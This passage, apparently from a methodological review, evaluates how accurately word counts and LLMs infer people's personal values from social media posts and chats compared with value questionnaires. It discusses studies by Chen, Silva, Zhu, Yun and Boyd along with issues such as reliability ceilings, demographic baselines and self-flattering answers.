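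Testing nineteen values also creates nineteen chances for a false positive. At the usual 5% threshold, a worthless method would appear to work for about one value. Peng and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests.

### The ceiling set by imperfect measures

Random error in the questionnaire and in the text scores limits how well the two can correlate. The highest correlation to expect is:

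ceiling = √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the text scores)

The median reliabilities from the study by Yun and colleagues, 0.72 and 0.78, put the ceiling at √(0.72 × 0.78), or about 0.75. An observed correlation of 0.45 would then correspond to a correlation of 0.45/0.75, or 0.60, between scores without random error.

A short questionnaire lowers the ceiling on the correlation between text scores and questionnaire scores. The 21-item PVQ has an average reliability of 0.57, so if the text scores have a reliability of 0.67, the ceiling is 0.62 and a good method could look mediocre.

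The correction can also make the correlation too high if the reliability estimate is too low. Alpha probably understates how repeatable the questionnaire scores are, because Schwartz chose varied items on purpose. Asking some participants to repeat the questionnaire after a few weeks would give a better estimate. Researchers should always publish the uncorrected correlation as well, since anyone who uses a person's text score also gets its errors.

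### A baseline that knows only age, sex and country

A method can predict people's values better than the average profile does without detecting anything specific to the individual. Someone who posts about grandchildren and a pension is probably over 60, and older people tend to care more about tradition. An LLM that gave every such writer a high score for tradition would be right more often than chance, but it would be wrong about a grandmother who has just left the church.

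To check whether the LLM is relying on demographic stereotypes, researchers can give it only each person's age, sex and country and have it produce a profile. They can also use the development group to fit a simple statistical formula that predicts values from those three facts, since the LLM's stereotypes may be less accurate than the real averages. The scores from text should be more accurate than both sets of predictions, and should also distinguish between people of the same age, sex and country.

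Peng and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind across 164 outcomes, using 14 demographic facts. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error, with error expressed as a share of the answer scale.

| Basis for the answers | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no LLM | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| LLM with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| LLM with demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
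| LLM with all of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of about 75% is only about 12 percentage points above the 63% that random answers reach. Adding more than 500 answers from each person to their demographics barely improved accuracy, though it did improve the correlation. The two measures can diverge because a model may get better at ranking people without its predictions getting closer to their actual answers.

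The stand-ins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, so a fair test should report the spread of the scores. It should also report agreement separately for different groups, because Peng and colleagues found that the stand-ins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. If the same holds for values, the profiles would be least accurate for some of the people whose priorities are most distinctive.

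### Telling a value from its neighbours and from personality

A score labelled "stimulation" may correlate with stimulation on the questionnaire and still measure something else. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several characteristics by several methods and setting out all the correlations in one table. Two measures of the same characteristic should agree better than measures of different ones. Here is part of such a table, with invented numbers:

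| Score from text | Questionnaire: tradition | Questionnaire: conformity | Questionnaire: stimulation | Questionnaire: extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | **0.40** | 0.25 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Conformity | 0.35 | **0.20** | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Stimulation | −0.15 | −0.20 | **0.25** | 0.45 |

The tradition score passes the test because it correlates most strongly with tradition on the questionnaire, less with the neighbouring value of conformity, and negatively with stimulation, as expected from the circle of values. The conformity score correlates more strongly with tradition than with conformity, so the researcher should probably merge the two scores. The stimulation score mostly reflects extraversion, perhaps because the LLM mistakes lively writing for a love of adventure. To detect this problem, the researcher needs to give participants a short personality questionnaire as well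 as the PVQ-RR.

The full table also includes the correlations among the text scores. *Using Machine Learning to Advance Personality Assessment and Theory* (Bleidorn and Hopwood, 2019) cites a study of more than 66,000 Facebook users in which the average correlation between five personality traits was 0.29 when a program inferred them from language, but 0.19 when questionnaires measured them. One likely cause is that a program uses the same evidence for several traits. For example, in another Facebook study, liking the brand Hello Kitty predicted high openness and low scores on three other traits. An LLM could similarly inflate the correlations between values if it scores them all from one general impression of the writer.

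Researchers rarely make this check. Novikov and colleagues found that only one of their 220 studies came close to it. In two studies that published the relevant figures, predicted traits often correlated less with the same traits on the questionnaire than with other traits.

### Later text, new places and new models

After six months or a year, the researchers should build new profiles from what participants have written since and ask them to repeat the questionnaire. If the questionnaire scores have barely moved but the text scores have changed a lot, the text scores probably reflect events in people's lives. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) reran the model on the same text in a different order for 50 participants, but that cannot replace a later test on new text.

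Success on one platform may not carry over to another. Bleidorn and Hopwood point out that testing on held-back members of one sample can't rule out that the results depend on peculiarities the whole sample shares. Novikov and colleagues describe an experiment that swapped personality models between Facebook posts and transcribed speech. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.60 on one collection and from 0.61 to 0.53 on the other. A transfer test should keep the prompts and thresholds fixed, because adjusting them to the new platform would turn the new sample into another development group. For a new language or country, only the baselines should change, since a different population has a different typical profile.

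A new model version also needs a new test. Zhang and Ma checked how many of 16 psychological effects LLM stand-ins reproduced. Two versions of DeepSeek V3 reproduced seven each, while the later V4-Flash reproduced eleven. But newer models don't always do better. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro but got their best overall results from GPT-4.1. Repeating the test on the same people is easy, but if researchers keep choosing whichever model does best on them, those people gradually become part of the development group. It would be wise to recruit more participants than the first test needs and set some of their answers aside for testing later models.

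## What comparisons with questionnaires have found

Researchers compared people's posts with their answers to value questionnaires years before LLMs could analyze the posts. The early methods only counted words, but researchers tested them on posts that real people had already written and compared the results with those same people's answers, which some later studies with LLMs have not done.

### Word counts on Reddit

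In *Understanding Individuals' Personal Values from Social Media Word Use*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2014) invited Reddit users to take the 21-item PVQ and got 1,305 usable responses. They kept the 799 people with at least 100 downloadable posts or comments and took up to 1,000 of the most recent from each. The median participant supplied about 15,500 words. Participants had presumably written nearly all of this text before they saw the invitation, so it was passively collected.

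The short PVQ has only two or three questions per value, and alpha for the ten values went as low as 0.27. Chen and colleagues therefore used the four higher-order groups, with hedonism on its own as a fifth. They centred the scores, then measured how often each person used words from various categories, such as family, work and anger. The categories come from a dictionary called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). These were some of the strongest correlations:

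| Word category | Value group | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Words that include ("with", "we") | Self-transcendence | 0.18 |
| Health | Self-transcendence | 0.18 |
| Family | Openness to change | −0.16 |
| Work | Hedonism | −0.16 |
| Swearing | Hedonism | 0.16 |
| Home | Self-enhancement | −0.15 |
| Family | Conservation | 0.13 |

No word category had a correlation that reached 0.2 with any group of values. Most of the links make sense, though Chen and colleagues couldn't explain why people who value conservation used more words like "see" and "red".

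Swearing usually doesn't express a value, but people who put conservation first swore slightly less (−0.11), perhaps because conformity includes not upsetting others. Labelling only posts about values would discard this evidence.

Chen and colleagues next combined the word categories into a formula for each value group. The formulas' predictions correlated with people's questionnaire scores at 0.35 to 0.41. These correlations may be inflated, because they mention no separate test group for this analysis. With roughly 50 word categories and 799 people, a formula fitted to random data would reach a correlation of about 0.25 with the scores it was fitted to.

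Their second analysis is more trustworthy. They trained programs to predict whether a person scored in the top or bottom half on each value group, and tested them by cross-validation. They divided the participants into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, then repeated this until every part had served as the test. The usual score for such a task is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the program ranks a random person from the top half above a random person from the bottom half. Guessing gets 0.5.

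The best program for each group had an AUC of 0.56 to 0.61 and put 56% to 59% of people in the correct half. If the scores follow a bell curve, those AUCs correspond to correlations of about 0.13 to 0.24, well below what the first analysis found. Errors in the questionnaire can't explain much of this weakness. Alpha for the five groups was above 0.50, and correcting for an alpha of even 0.50 would raise a correlation of 0.24 only to 0.34.

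Chen and colleagues suggest using such predictions to find people who might volunteer, which could work on a large site. At the accuracy they found for self-transcendence, about two thirds of people in the top tenth of predictions would really be above average, compared with half of people picked at random. The predictions would be nearly useless for judging one applicant, and they agree that the predictions are too weak to classify individuals.

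### Facebook posts in Singapore

Amila Silva, Pei-Chi Lo and Ee-Peng Lim reported much higher accuracy in *On Predicting Personal Values of Social Media Users using Community-Specific Language Features*. The 125 students in their study took the SVS and shared their Facebook archives without the sensitive posts. Alpha for the same five value groups was between 0.73 and 0.86, so the questionnaire scores were more reliable than in the Reddit study.

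Many Singaporeans write in Singlish, which mixes English with words from Malay, Chinese dialects and Indian languages. The LIWC dictionary lacks some of these words, such as "chim", which means difficult. Silva and colleagues trained a program on about 150,000 Singapore tweets to find words that occur in similar contexts to those in the dictionary, and added 9,640 of them. The expanded dictionary covered 36% of the different words in the students' posts, up from 34%.

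The table gives the AUC for telling the top half of students from the bottom half. The first three columns use posts alone, and the full model also uses profile information such as interests and groups.

| Value group | Chen and colleagues' approach | Best 15 LIWC categories | Best 15 with Singlish words | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
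| Conservation | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Openness to change | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Hedonism | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Adding Singlish changed the AUC by between −0.01 and +0.05. With 125 people, each figure has a margin of error of about ±0.09. The gain appears in four of five groups, so it may be real, but this study is too small to establish it.

The bigger jump, from the first column to the second, comes from using 15 of the 90 word categories instead of all of them. Dropping useless categories is sensible with so few people, but if the researchers chose the 15 on all 125 students and cross-validated afterwards, the students in each test part had already helped to pick the categories. By a rough calculation that treats the categories as unrelated to each other, this alone would produce an AUC of around 0.7 even if no category had anything to do with values. Silva and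 colleagues don't say whether they repeated the choice within each training part.

The highest result, an AUC of 0.87, also looks too good to be true. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.78 with the questionnaire. Because the questionnaire itself has errors, even a perfect measure of self-transcendence could hardly correlate with it above 0.9, so posts and profiles would have to reveal the value almost completely. Testing the method on a new group of students would show whether they do.

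A more convincing explanation for part of the full model's gain is that it uses its score for one value group to adjust the others. For example, a low score for conservation raises the score for openness to change. These groups are opposites on the circle, so the adjustment will usually help, but it will go wrong for the unusual person who cares about both.

Silva and colleagues then predicted the values of 85,308 Twitter users with a version of the model that uses only posts, and checked whether the predictions formed the circle described by Schwartz's theory. This is a weak check, because the model learned some of the relationships between values from the students and applies them to everyone. The predictions also exaggerated the correlation between conservation and self-transcendence, which was 0.10 in the students' own answers but 0.43 in the Twitter predictions. The Twitter users may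 differ from the students, but the predictions for these two values also draw on some of the same words, such as "we" and words for anger and sadness.

When the researchers left out the middle fifth of students, the AUC for openness to change rose from 0.81 to 0.87. The higher figure makes the method look better than it would be in practice, because extreme cases are easier to classify and users would have to classify average ones too.

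### EAVIT's simulated people

To support their proposal, Zhu and colleagues ran a simulation in which GPT-4 played 20 survey respondents. Given each respondent's answers, it wrote the opinions that person might hold on 20 set topics, such as space exploration, school uniforms and respecting one's parents. EAVIT labelled the 400 texts and recovered the original answers with a mean accuracy of 0.78. The better of two ways of prompting GPT-4o alone reached 0.71, and an older trained classifier reached 0.62.

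GPT-4 often put the survey answers into the texts almost word for word, though few real people use the wording of a value survey to explain their opinions. For example, the survey question about hedonism describes a person who likes to have a good time and "spoil oneself", and one of the simulated people opposes abandoning television because it is very important "to have a good time and spoil myself".

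The scoring is more lenient than the word "accuracy" suggests. EAVIT decides only whether a person holds a value, and says yes if at least 3 of the 20 texts are relevant to it. Zhu and colleagues convert each survey answer to a number between 0 and 1 and count EAVIT's verdict, which is 0 or 1, as correct if it is less than 0.5 away:

| Survey answer | Converted score | Verdict that counts as correct |
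|---|---|---|
| Very much like me | 1.00 | Holds the value |
| Like me | 0.71 | Holds the value |
| Somewhat like me | 0.43 | Doesn't hold it |
| A little like me | 0.14 | Doesn't hold it |
| Not like me, or not at all like me | 0 | Doesn't hold it |

The test therefore does not distinguish "very much like me" from "like me", or "somewhat like me" from "not at all like me". It also uses uncentred answers, so a person who answers "like me" to everything counts as holding all ten values.

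A program that never read the texts could do quite well on this test. If 60% of the answers were "like me" or stronger, it would score 0.60 by saying yes every time. It could do better by guessing the majority answer for each value. If three quarters of the respondents fell on the same side of the "like me" cutoff on each question, this would score 0.75, close to EAVIT's 0.78. Zhu and colleagues don't report how the answers were distributed, so EAVIT's score could be a large improvement over guessing or hardly any.

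The three-text rule also counts texts that oppose a value. The topics include whether we should carry on the habits of our elders and whether we should adopt atheism. Someone who argues against tradition on both needs only one more text opposing tradition to count as traditional.

### An LLM and twenty real people

Yun and colleagues came much closer to a real test. They recruited 20 people through their own networks. The participants, who were 23 years old on average and had 15 cultural identities between them, chatted with a bot called Day for at least eight sessions of five minutes or more. Most enjoyed it enough to go well beyond the minimum, and participants chatted for an average of 3.3 hours over about 24 days. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote Day's messages. Gemini 2.5 Pro later read each person's chats and answered the 57 questions of the PVQ-RR on their behalf.

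Day's basic instructions were to be a curious friend and didn't mention values. But before each session, Gemini planned how Day should approach the person, and one version of Gemini's prompt included a question about the person's "core motivations, fears, values". The chats were therefore probably more revealing than an ordinary log of someone using an assistant. But they covered some parts of life thinly. Only 6% of the topics were about culture, compared with 23% about people and 22% about lifestyle.

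Gemini's answer matched the participant's exactly 30.1% of the time and was within one point 63.6% of the time. These figures seem to describe answers to single questions rather than scores for whole values, because every percentage reported for an individual value is a multiple of 1/63. That fits three questions answered by 21 people, although the study says it had 20 participants.

It is easy to be within one point of someone's answer on a six-point scale. Two people who answered at random would be that close 44% of the time. Someone who always answered 5 would be within one point of everyone who chose 4, 5 or 6, which for a popular value is nearly everyone.

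The results for individual values show how this affects the figures. The last column is a weighted kappa, which gives large misses more weight than small ones.

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Stimulation | 34.9% | 61.9% | 0.37 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Power: resources | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
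| Security: societal | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Face | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction: thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

Three quarters of Gemini's ratings for independent thought were within a point of the participants' own, but the kappa was almost zero. This is probably because nearly everybody in this young and educated group rated independent thought highly, and Gemini gave nearly everybody a high rating but did not distinguish those who cared about it most. On humility, Gemini was often off by more than a point, yet its ratings separated the humbler participants from the others better than they did for any other value.

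### What the correlation of 0.58 measures

Yun and colleagues also report a correlation of about 0.58 between the questionnaire and Gemini's answers. They describe it as "aggregated" at the value level but don't explain how they combined the participants' data. They may have correlated each person's nineteen scores and averaged the results, pooled all the participants' scores, or correlated the group's average scores for the nineteen values.

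A model scores higher on all three calculations if it knows the usual order of values, so the 0.58 doesn't show how well Gemini distinguished between people. It may not be higher than the average-profile baseline, which Yun and colleagues did not calculate.

The kappas are better evidence of how well Gemini tells people apart, and they average about 0.25 across the nineteen values. This average slightly understates Gemini's accuracy, because answers to single questions contain more random error than scores that average three of them. Allowing for that, the correlation across people for a typical value might be between 0.3 and 0.4. With only 20 participants, the result for any single value is imprecise, and the 0.48 for humility may be partly due to chance. Yun and colleagues ask readers to treat their figures as descriptive.

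Gemini also tended to overestimate how much participants cared about self-direction and underestimate how much they cared about tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect that it picked up a bias toward openness to change from its training data. This is plausible, since LLMs also tend to find too much openness when they label single posts. But the conversations could also have produced the bias, because a friendly chat about weekend plans and coursework gives people many chances to describe their own choices and few to explain what their family traditions mean to them.

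### Inferring low importance from silence

One participant had rated the security and stability of his country 5 out of 6, but Gemini gave him 2, with the explanation that this was "not really something I think about". The subject had never come up in his chats. Yun and colleagues call this an "inferred-from-silence" error.

The prompt made such errors likely. It required a score from 1 to 6 on every question, along with a confidence level and evidence from the conversations, and gave the model no way to answer that there was no evidence. Letting the model leave questions blank would be easy to test on the same chats.

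The method can sometimes work even when a person hasn't discussed a subject directly. Another participant never directly discussed national security either, but Gemini gave him 5 out of 6, the same as his own answer. It had connected his interest in a war strategy game, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. He was impressed that it hadn't given him a 6, because he had also talked about the horrors of war.

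But similar reasoning failed for a man who rated caring for nature 6 out of 6 and got a 2 from Gemini. He thought his talk about meditation should have shown this value. Gemini also gave a third man a 5 for wanting power over people, based on his habit of provoking the chatbot to see how it would react. He had rated himself 2 and called himself curious rather than controlling.

### When people believe the explanation

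The man with the low score for national security accepted it after reading Gemini's explanation, saying, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself. But it seems at least as likely that the fluent explanation persuaded him to abandon an answer he had given for good reasons, since people can care about their country's safety without thinking about it every day.

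This makes it risky to test a profile by asking the person whether it is right. Yun and colleagues acknowledge this risk and distinguish how accurate the profiles seemed to participants from how accurate they were. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, but all 20 had spent a long interview reading personalised explanations.

A blind choice is less open to bias. Without knowing which was which, participants compared a chart of their questionnaire scores with a chart of Gemini's scores and chose the one that represented their values better. Fifteen chose the questionnaire and five chose Gemini. They hadn't yet read Gemini's reasons for its answers, so those reasons couldn't have swayed them. The questionnaire had an advantage, because people might recognise their own earlier answers in its chart. Some of the five who preferred Gemini's chart blamed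 the way they had filled in the questionnaire. One had misread questions about leadership, and another said that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle.

Another part of the study shows how easily people recognise themselves. An LLM (Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered questions in the participant's voice, including questions that the participant had written, such as what love means to them. It did so in four versions, and participants rated each from 1 to 6 for how much it sounded like them without knowing which was which:

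| Basis for the answers | Average rating on participants' own questions |
|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.83 |
| The person's questionnaire scores | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the person | 2.27 |

The version with random values still scored above the middle of the scale. Some participants said it was pleasant and general enough to fit almost anyone. The version based on chats clearly did better, but some of its advantage came from copying how people write, which a model can do without knowing what they value. One participant said her imitation used her exact words.

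### Other ways of checking

Kostina and colleagues (2026) had LLMs identify the main values in 12 two-hour interviews with residents of China, and compared the results with experts' judgements rather than the speakers' own answers. They also asked whether a model's answers vary more from prompt to prompt when the experts disagree more. As with labels for single posts, agreement with expert readers doesn't show that the speakers would describe themselves in the same way.

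*From Affect to Values* compared values inferred from people's words with the same people's answers to a Chinese version of the 21-item PVQ. It correlated the text scores with raw and centred questionnaire scores, and also with each person's average rating across all the questions. This last correlation is a useful check because, if cheerful writers also tend to agree with everything on a questionnaire, a text score could match the raw ratings without reflecting the writer's priorities. Yun and colleagues could run the same check on the data they already have.

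### Comparison with personality and mental health

Research on inferring personality is further along than research on inferring values. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* describes the accuracy of LLMs as modest when they infer traits from social media and other writing, and reports better results from interviews and other long conversations. LLMs will probably not infer values from posts more accurately than traits, since fewer posts contain evidence about values.

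*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, a study of mental health, shows how well LLMs can do with text that suits the purpose. People recorded a few minutes of audio about their lives, and LLMs rated these accounts for signs of various psychological problems. The ratings correlated with the participants' own reports at 0.42 on average. In earlier research, reports from people such as close friends, family and clinicians agreed with self-reports at 0.43 to 0.45, so the LLMs did about as well as someone who knows the person. The LLMs' ratings of each problem also agreed more with self-reports of that problem than with self-reports of other problems.

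A good match with the questionnaire is therefore possible for values, but the diaries had an advantage over old posts because the researchers asked for them. A person who is anxious or low will also often show it when describing an ordinary day, while someone who cares deeply about tradition may describe many ordinary days before having a reason to mention it.

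## When the text and the questionnaire disagree

Questionnaire answers can be wrong too, although the comparisons so far counted every disagreement with them as an error in the text score. In the study by Yun and colleagues, five of the 20 participants thought the LLM's chart represented their values better than the chart of their own answers did.

### The argument for believing the text

Zhu and colleagues think text is harder to fake, because a selfish person who hides his selfishness on a questionnaire will probably still show it online. Written out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

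1. People make themselves look better on questionnaires than they are.
2. They are less guarded when they write for their own purposes.
3. This less guarded writing contains enough evidence for someone else to judge their values correctly.
4. So when the text and the questionnaire disagree, the text is more likely to be right.

Zhu and colleagues' conclusion follows only if the text contains enough evidence of the person's values, an assumption they don't state. A man's posts may be sincere but contain too little of this evidence because they are all about football.

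The experiment with simulated people can't support the argument, because it treated the questionnaire answers as the respondents' true values. If one of the 20 survey respondents had lied about caring for others, GPT-4 would still have written caring opinions for that person, and EAVIT would have been marked correct for identifying benevolence in those opinions.

### Do people flatter themselves on value questionnaires?

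Socially desirable responding is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Values seem especially prone to it because they are, by definition, goals that people consider desirable. *A Conceptual Framework for Understanding Variability in Student Perceptions* makes this point and predicts that the bias will be strongest for values that a person's surroundings encourage. A selfish man would then exaggerate whatever his community admires, which could be kindness in one place and ambition in another.

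Centring solves only part of the problem, because people flatter themselves on some values and not others. Suppose the selfish man adds one point each to benevolence and universalism, and rates the other eight values honestly. His average rises by 0.2, so after centring those two scores are still 0.8 too high and the other eight are 0.2 too low.

Researchers measure this tendency by asking about conduct that is admirable but rare. One item is "I always obey laws, even if I'm unlikely to get caught". People who agree with many such items may be exaggerating. But someone who cares a lot about conformity may really obey the law when nobody is watching.

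*Value priorities and social desirability* (1997) tested both explanations on 207 Israeli adults and 131 Finnish social work students. In both groups, people who scored high on social desirability cared more about values that keep the peace, such as conformity and benevolence, and less about values that can disturb it, such as hedonism and power, as expected if their answers reflected real priorities. If they were just flattering themselves, they should have rated values in general as more important and copied the priorities of the people around them. There was only weak evidence of the first and none of the second. *Value priorities, impression management and self-deceptive enhancement* (Danioni and Barni, 2021) found much the same for impression management, the deliberate kind of self-flattery.

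These results don't fully rule out dishonest answers on the questionnaires, because someone who lies to seem agreeable would also claim to value conformity and benevolence. A measure that people find harder to control would help distinguish those who hold these values from those who only claim to. In *The Relationship between Self-Report and Indirect Measures of Values*, 73 people took the 21-item PVQ and a timed sorting test. The test compares how fast people sort words when "power" and "important" share a response with how fast they sort them when "power" and "unimportant" share one.

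People who scored higher on impression management rated universalism and benevolence higher on the PVQ, and power and achievement lower. Their results on the timed test showed no such link. This pattern would be expected if some people answered the PVQ to make themselves look good. However, with 73 people, only correlations above about 0.23 are statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a weaker one. It also found no sign that the two measures agreed less among people who scored high on impression management.

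The closest thing to Zhu and colleagues' selfish person comes from an experiment by Dentale and colleagues, which the same paper describes. Participants divided fictitious money between themselves and someone else, and also described their own behaviour. Of these two measures, results on a timed sorting test were related only to how participants divided the money, and questionnaire answers only to how they described themselves. Selfish people who claim to be caring would produce this pattern. But the money wasn't real, and a sorting test is not a text, so the experiment doesn't show that the participants' posts would have predicted their generosity any better than the questionnaire.

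How much people flatter themselves also depends on what they stand to gain. *Revisiting the balanced inventory of desirable responding* describes self-reports as most vulnerable where someone's reputation is at stake, and gives the example of offenders who understate their bad traits to seem low-risk. Volunteers in an anonymous survey have little reason to lie, so self-flattery is probably only a modest problem in research, though a serious one in hiring.

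Some wrong answers come from the wording of the question rather than from vanity. One PVQ portrait for power describes a person who thinks it is important to be rich and wants "a lot of money and expensive things". A woman who wants savings but dislikes luxury has no good way to answer. An LLM may do better here, and the one that Yun and colleagues used seemed to separate having money from showing it off. But asking her a clearer question would be simpler.

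### Is everyday writing less guarded?

The wish to make a good impression can affect public posts as well as questionnaires, because people who post in public write for an audience. According to *Social desirability bias in qualitative health research*, participants in open-ended research also overstate attitudes that society approves of and understate those it doesn't.

People who flatter themselves on questionnaires may even be the most careful about how they present themselves in writing. In *Impression management in daily life*, participants reported three times a day for ten days whether they were alone and how much self-control they had. Those who scored high on impression management reported more self-control when they were with other people. Friends and colleagues read what people post on a social network, so someone who hides his selfishness from a researcher will probably hide it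 there as well.

Writing also changes with the role a person is in. *Collective self-understanding* (Cork, Everson et al., 2022) describes earlier research in which the same people wrote in one style as parents and in another as feminists, even after the researchers controlled for topic. Both styles are genuine, but an archive drawn mostly from a parenting forum will show only one of them.

The best argument for using text is that an archive can cover many years. A selfish man can hide his selfishness for the ten minutes a questionnaire takes, but to hide it in ten years of posts he would have to avoid even small lapses, such as complaining that a friend wanted help moving house. Anonymous accounts and private messages should reveal more than posts under a real name. So some everyday writing is plausibly less guarded than a questionnaire, especially where the writer expected nobody important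 to read it.

### Faking a text profile

This advantage depends on the writers not knowing that someone will infer their values from the text. Once they know, they may be able to change their profiles quite easily. Clara, the invented writer from the section on building profiles, had 3 posts in favour of tradition and 9 against it, which gave her a net score of −0.5 and an adjusted score of −0.13. If she spent a few minutes deleting the 9 posts against tradition, her net score would rise to 1 and her adjusted score to 0.22, which would change her profile from mildly opposed to mildly in favour.

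Adding posts is almost as easy, since a chatbot can produce a year of kind remarks in an afternoon. Methods that count mentions are especially easy to fool because they don't measure whether the writer gave anything up. But a post about missing a concert to sit with a sick neighbour is as easy to invent as "kindness matters", so checking for sacrifices would help only until people learned what raises their score.

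Old text is safer because someone posting in 2015 couldn't have been trying to influence the assessment of a program that nobody had heard of, though they can still delete the post. Zhu and colleagues' term "strong non-falsifiability" is therefore a fair description of an archive that researchers collect before anyone has a reason to edit or delete what's in it. The term would stop being accurate if employers or insurers began to use such profiles, because people would then write with them in mind.

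Researchers could test how easily people can fake their values in everyday text. Dentale and colleagues had participants answer a value questionnaire a second time while trying to look as good as possible. A similar study could offer people a reward for appearing generous in their posts over the next three months, then compare how much their text scores and questionnaire scores changed.

### Values in people's own words

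In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) argue that questionnaires force people's values into categories that researchers chose in advance, while many people would describe their values in other terms, such as working hard or being a good mother. They also claim that people's own words predict behaviour better than questionnaires do.

In 2014, 767 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, completed three tasks in random order. They wrote about the values that guide their lives and about everything they had done in the past week, for at least six minutes each, and took the SVS. A program then grouped content words that tended to appear together into themes. It found 16 themes in the essays on values, such as faith ("God", "church") and work ("job", "hard"), and 27 in the essays on the past week, such as chores, gaming and pet care. A participant's score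 on a theme was the percentage of their words that belonged to it.

Boyd and colleagues counted how many of the behaviour themes were linked to at least one value:

| Measure of values | Number of scores | Behaviour themes with a link |
|---|---|---|
| Themes from the essays on values | 16 | 14 of 27 |
| SVS | 10 | 6 of 27 |

Only two behaviour themes, relaxation and meetings, had a link to the SVS and none to the essays.

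The links were weak. Boyd and colleagues counted any that explained at least 1% of the differences between people (a correlation of at least 0.1), and most correlations were below 0.2. With a correlation of 0.1, knowing whether someone is in the top half on a value lets a researcher guess correctly whether they are in the top half on the behaviour 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The essays also had more chances to produce a link, because they supplied 16 scores and the SVS only ten. But by a rough calculation, luck alone would link about two behaviour themes to the essays and one or two to the SVS, so luck explains little of the gap.

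The main objection is that the values and the behaviour both came from people's writing. "Friend" belongs to a value theme about social life and to two behaviour themes, and "money" and "spend" belong to the value theme of indulgence and the behaviour theme of financial concerns. Someone who uses these words a lot will score high on both the value and the behaviour themes. Parents will also mention their children in both essays, which may show that they have children more than what they value. The SVS lacked this advantage because it predicted what people wrote from numbers they had circled.

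Boyd and colleagues also had participants fill in a questionnaire about their recent behaviour. They report that the answers matched the essays very closely. Testing both measures of values against both measures of behaviour would have been fairer, but the paper gives results only for the essays.

One participant's essay shows how crude the scores can be. Boyd and colleagues think it reveals a coherent set of values where the SVS reveals very little. The writer's highest score is 5.95% on a theme called growth, more than twice the average. Five of the essay's 84 words are "life" or "live", in phrases such as "a healthy and normal life", and they account for the whole score. The phrase "hoping for the best" counts towards work because "best" is one of that theme's words. An LLM would avoid mistakes like these, but it would not remove the larger problem of taking values and behaviour from the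 same kind of source.

### The same method on Facebook

Boyd and colleagues then applied the 16 value themes to the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users who had each written at least 200 words. Of these, 1,260 had taken the SVS. The program found 30 new themes in the updates, including religiosity, student life, the game FarmVille and severe weather. The value themes again had far more links to these than the SVS scores did, and more of the links passed 0.2 than in the essay study.

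The objection is more serious here, because the value scores and the behaviour scores came from the same posts. Boyd and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by removing from the behaviour themes every word that was also in a value theme. But a single post can still raise both scores. In the invented update "God bless you all, praying for Grandma tonight", "God" counts towards the value theme of faith, while "bless" and "pray" count towards the behaviour theme of religiosity.

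Researchers could measure values from one year's posts and behaviour from the next year's. This would stop a single post from counting as evidence of both, but a person who likes religious phrases will use them in both years. Some of the themes also aren't behaviour in the ordinary sense. For example, a user who writes about tornado warnings probably does so because they live where tornadoes occur.

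The study shows that people who write about certain values also tend to write about certain activities, but not that text predicts what people do better than a questionnaire does.

### Evidence from outside both methods

To decide which measure is better, researchers need independent evidence, such as records of what people did or the judgement of people who know them. Questionnaires have been tested against such evidence for longer than text-based measures have, with modest results.

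*Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries* (Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen, 2024) compared the values of 20,464 voters with expert ratings of the positions of the parties they voted for. The last column shows the results converted into correlations.

| Party's position | Differences that values explain | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural issues, from green and liberal to traditional and nationalist | 8% | 0.28 |
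| Economic issues, from left to right | 4% | 0.20 |
| Populism | 1% | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.28 would put about 59% of people in the correct half, so values help predict how a person votes but leave most of the variation unexplained. People also vote out of loyalty to a party or because they like a candidate, so much of the remaining variation isn't due to errors in the questionnaire. The votes were also cast before people's values were measured, and Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen point out that someone might choose a party because its leader has a nice voice and later adopt its concern for the environment. A better test would measure values first and then record votes at the next election.

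Some values are much more strongly linked to matching everyday behaviour than others. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) found strong links for stimulation and tradition, moderate ones for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal ones for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. The weak result for benevolence matters for the argument about selfish people. Flattering self-descriptions could explain it, but so could social pressure, since people who don't much value kindness still help a friend when everyone expects them to.

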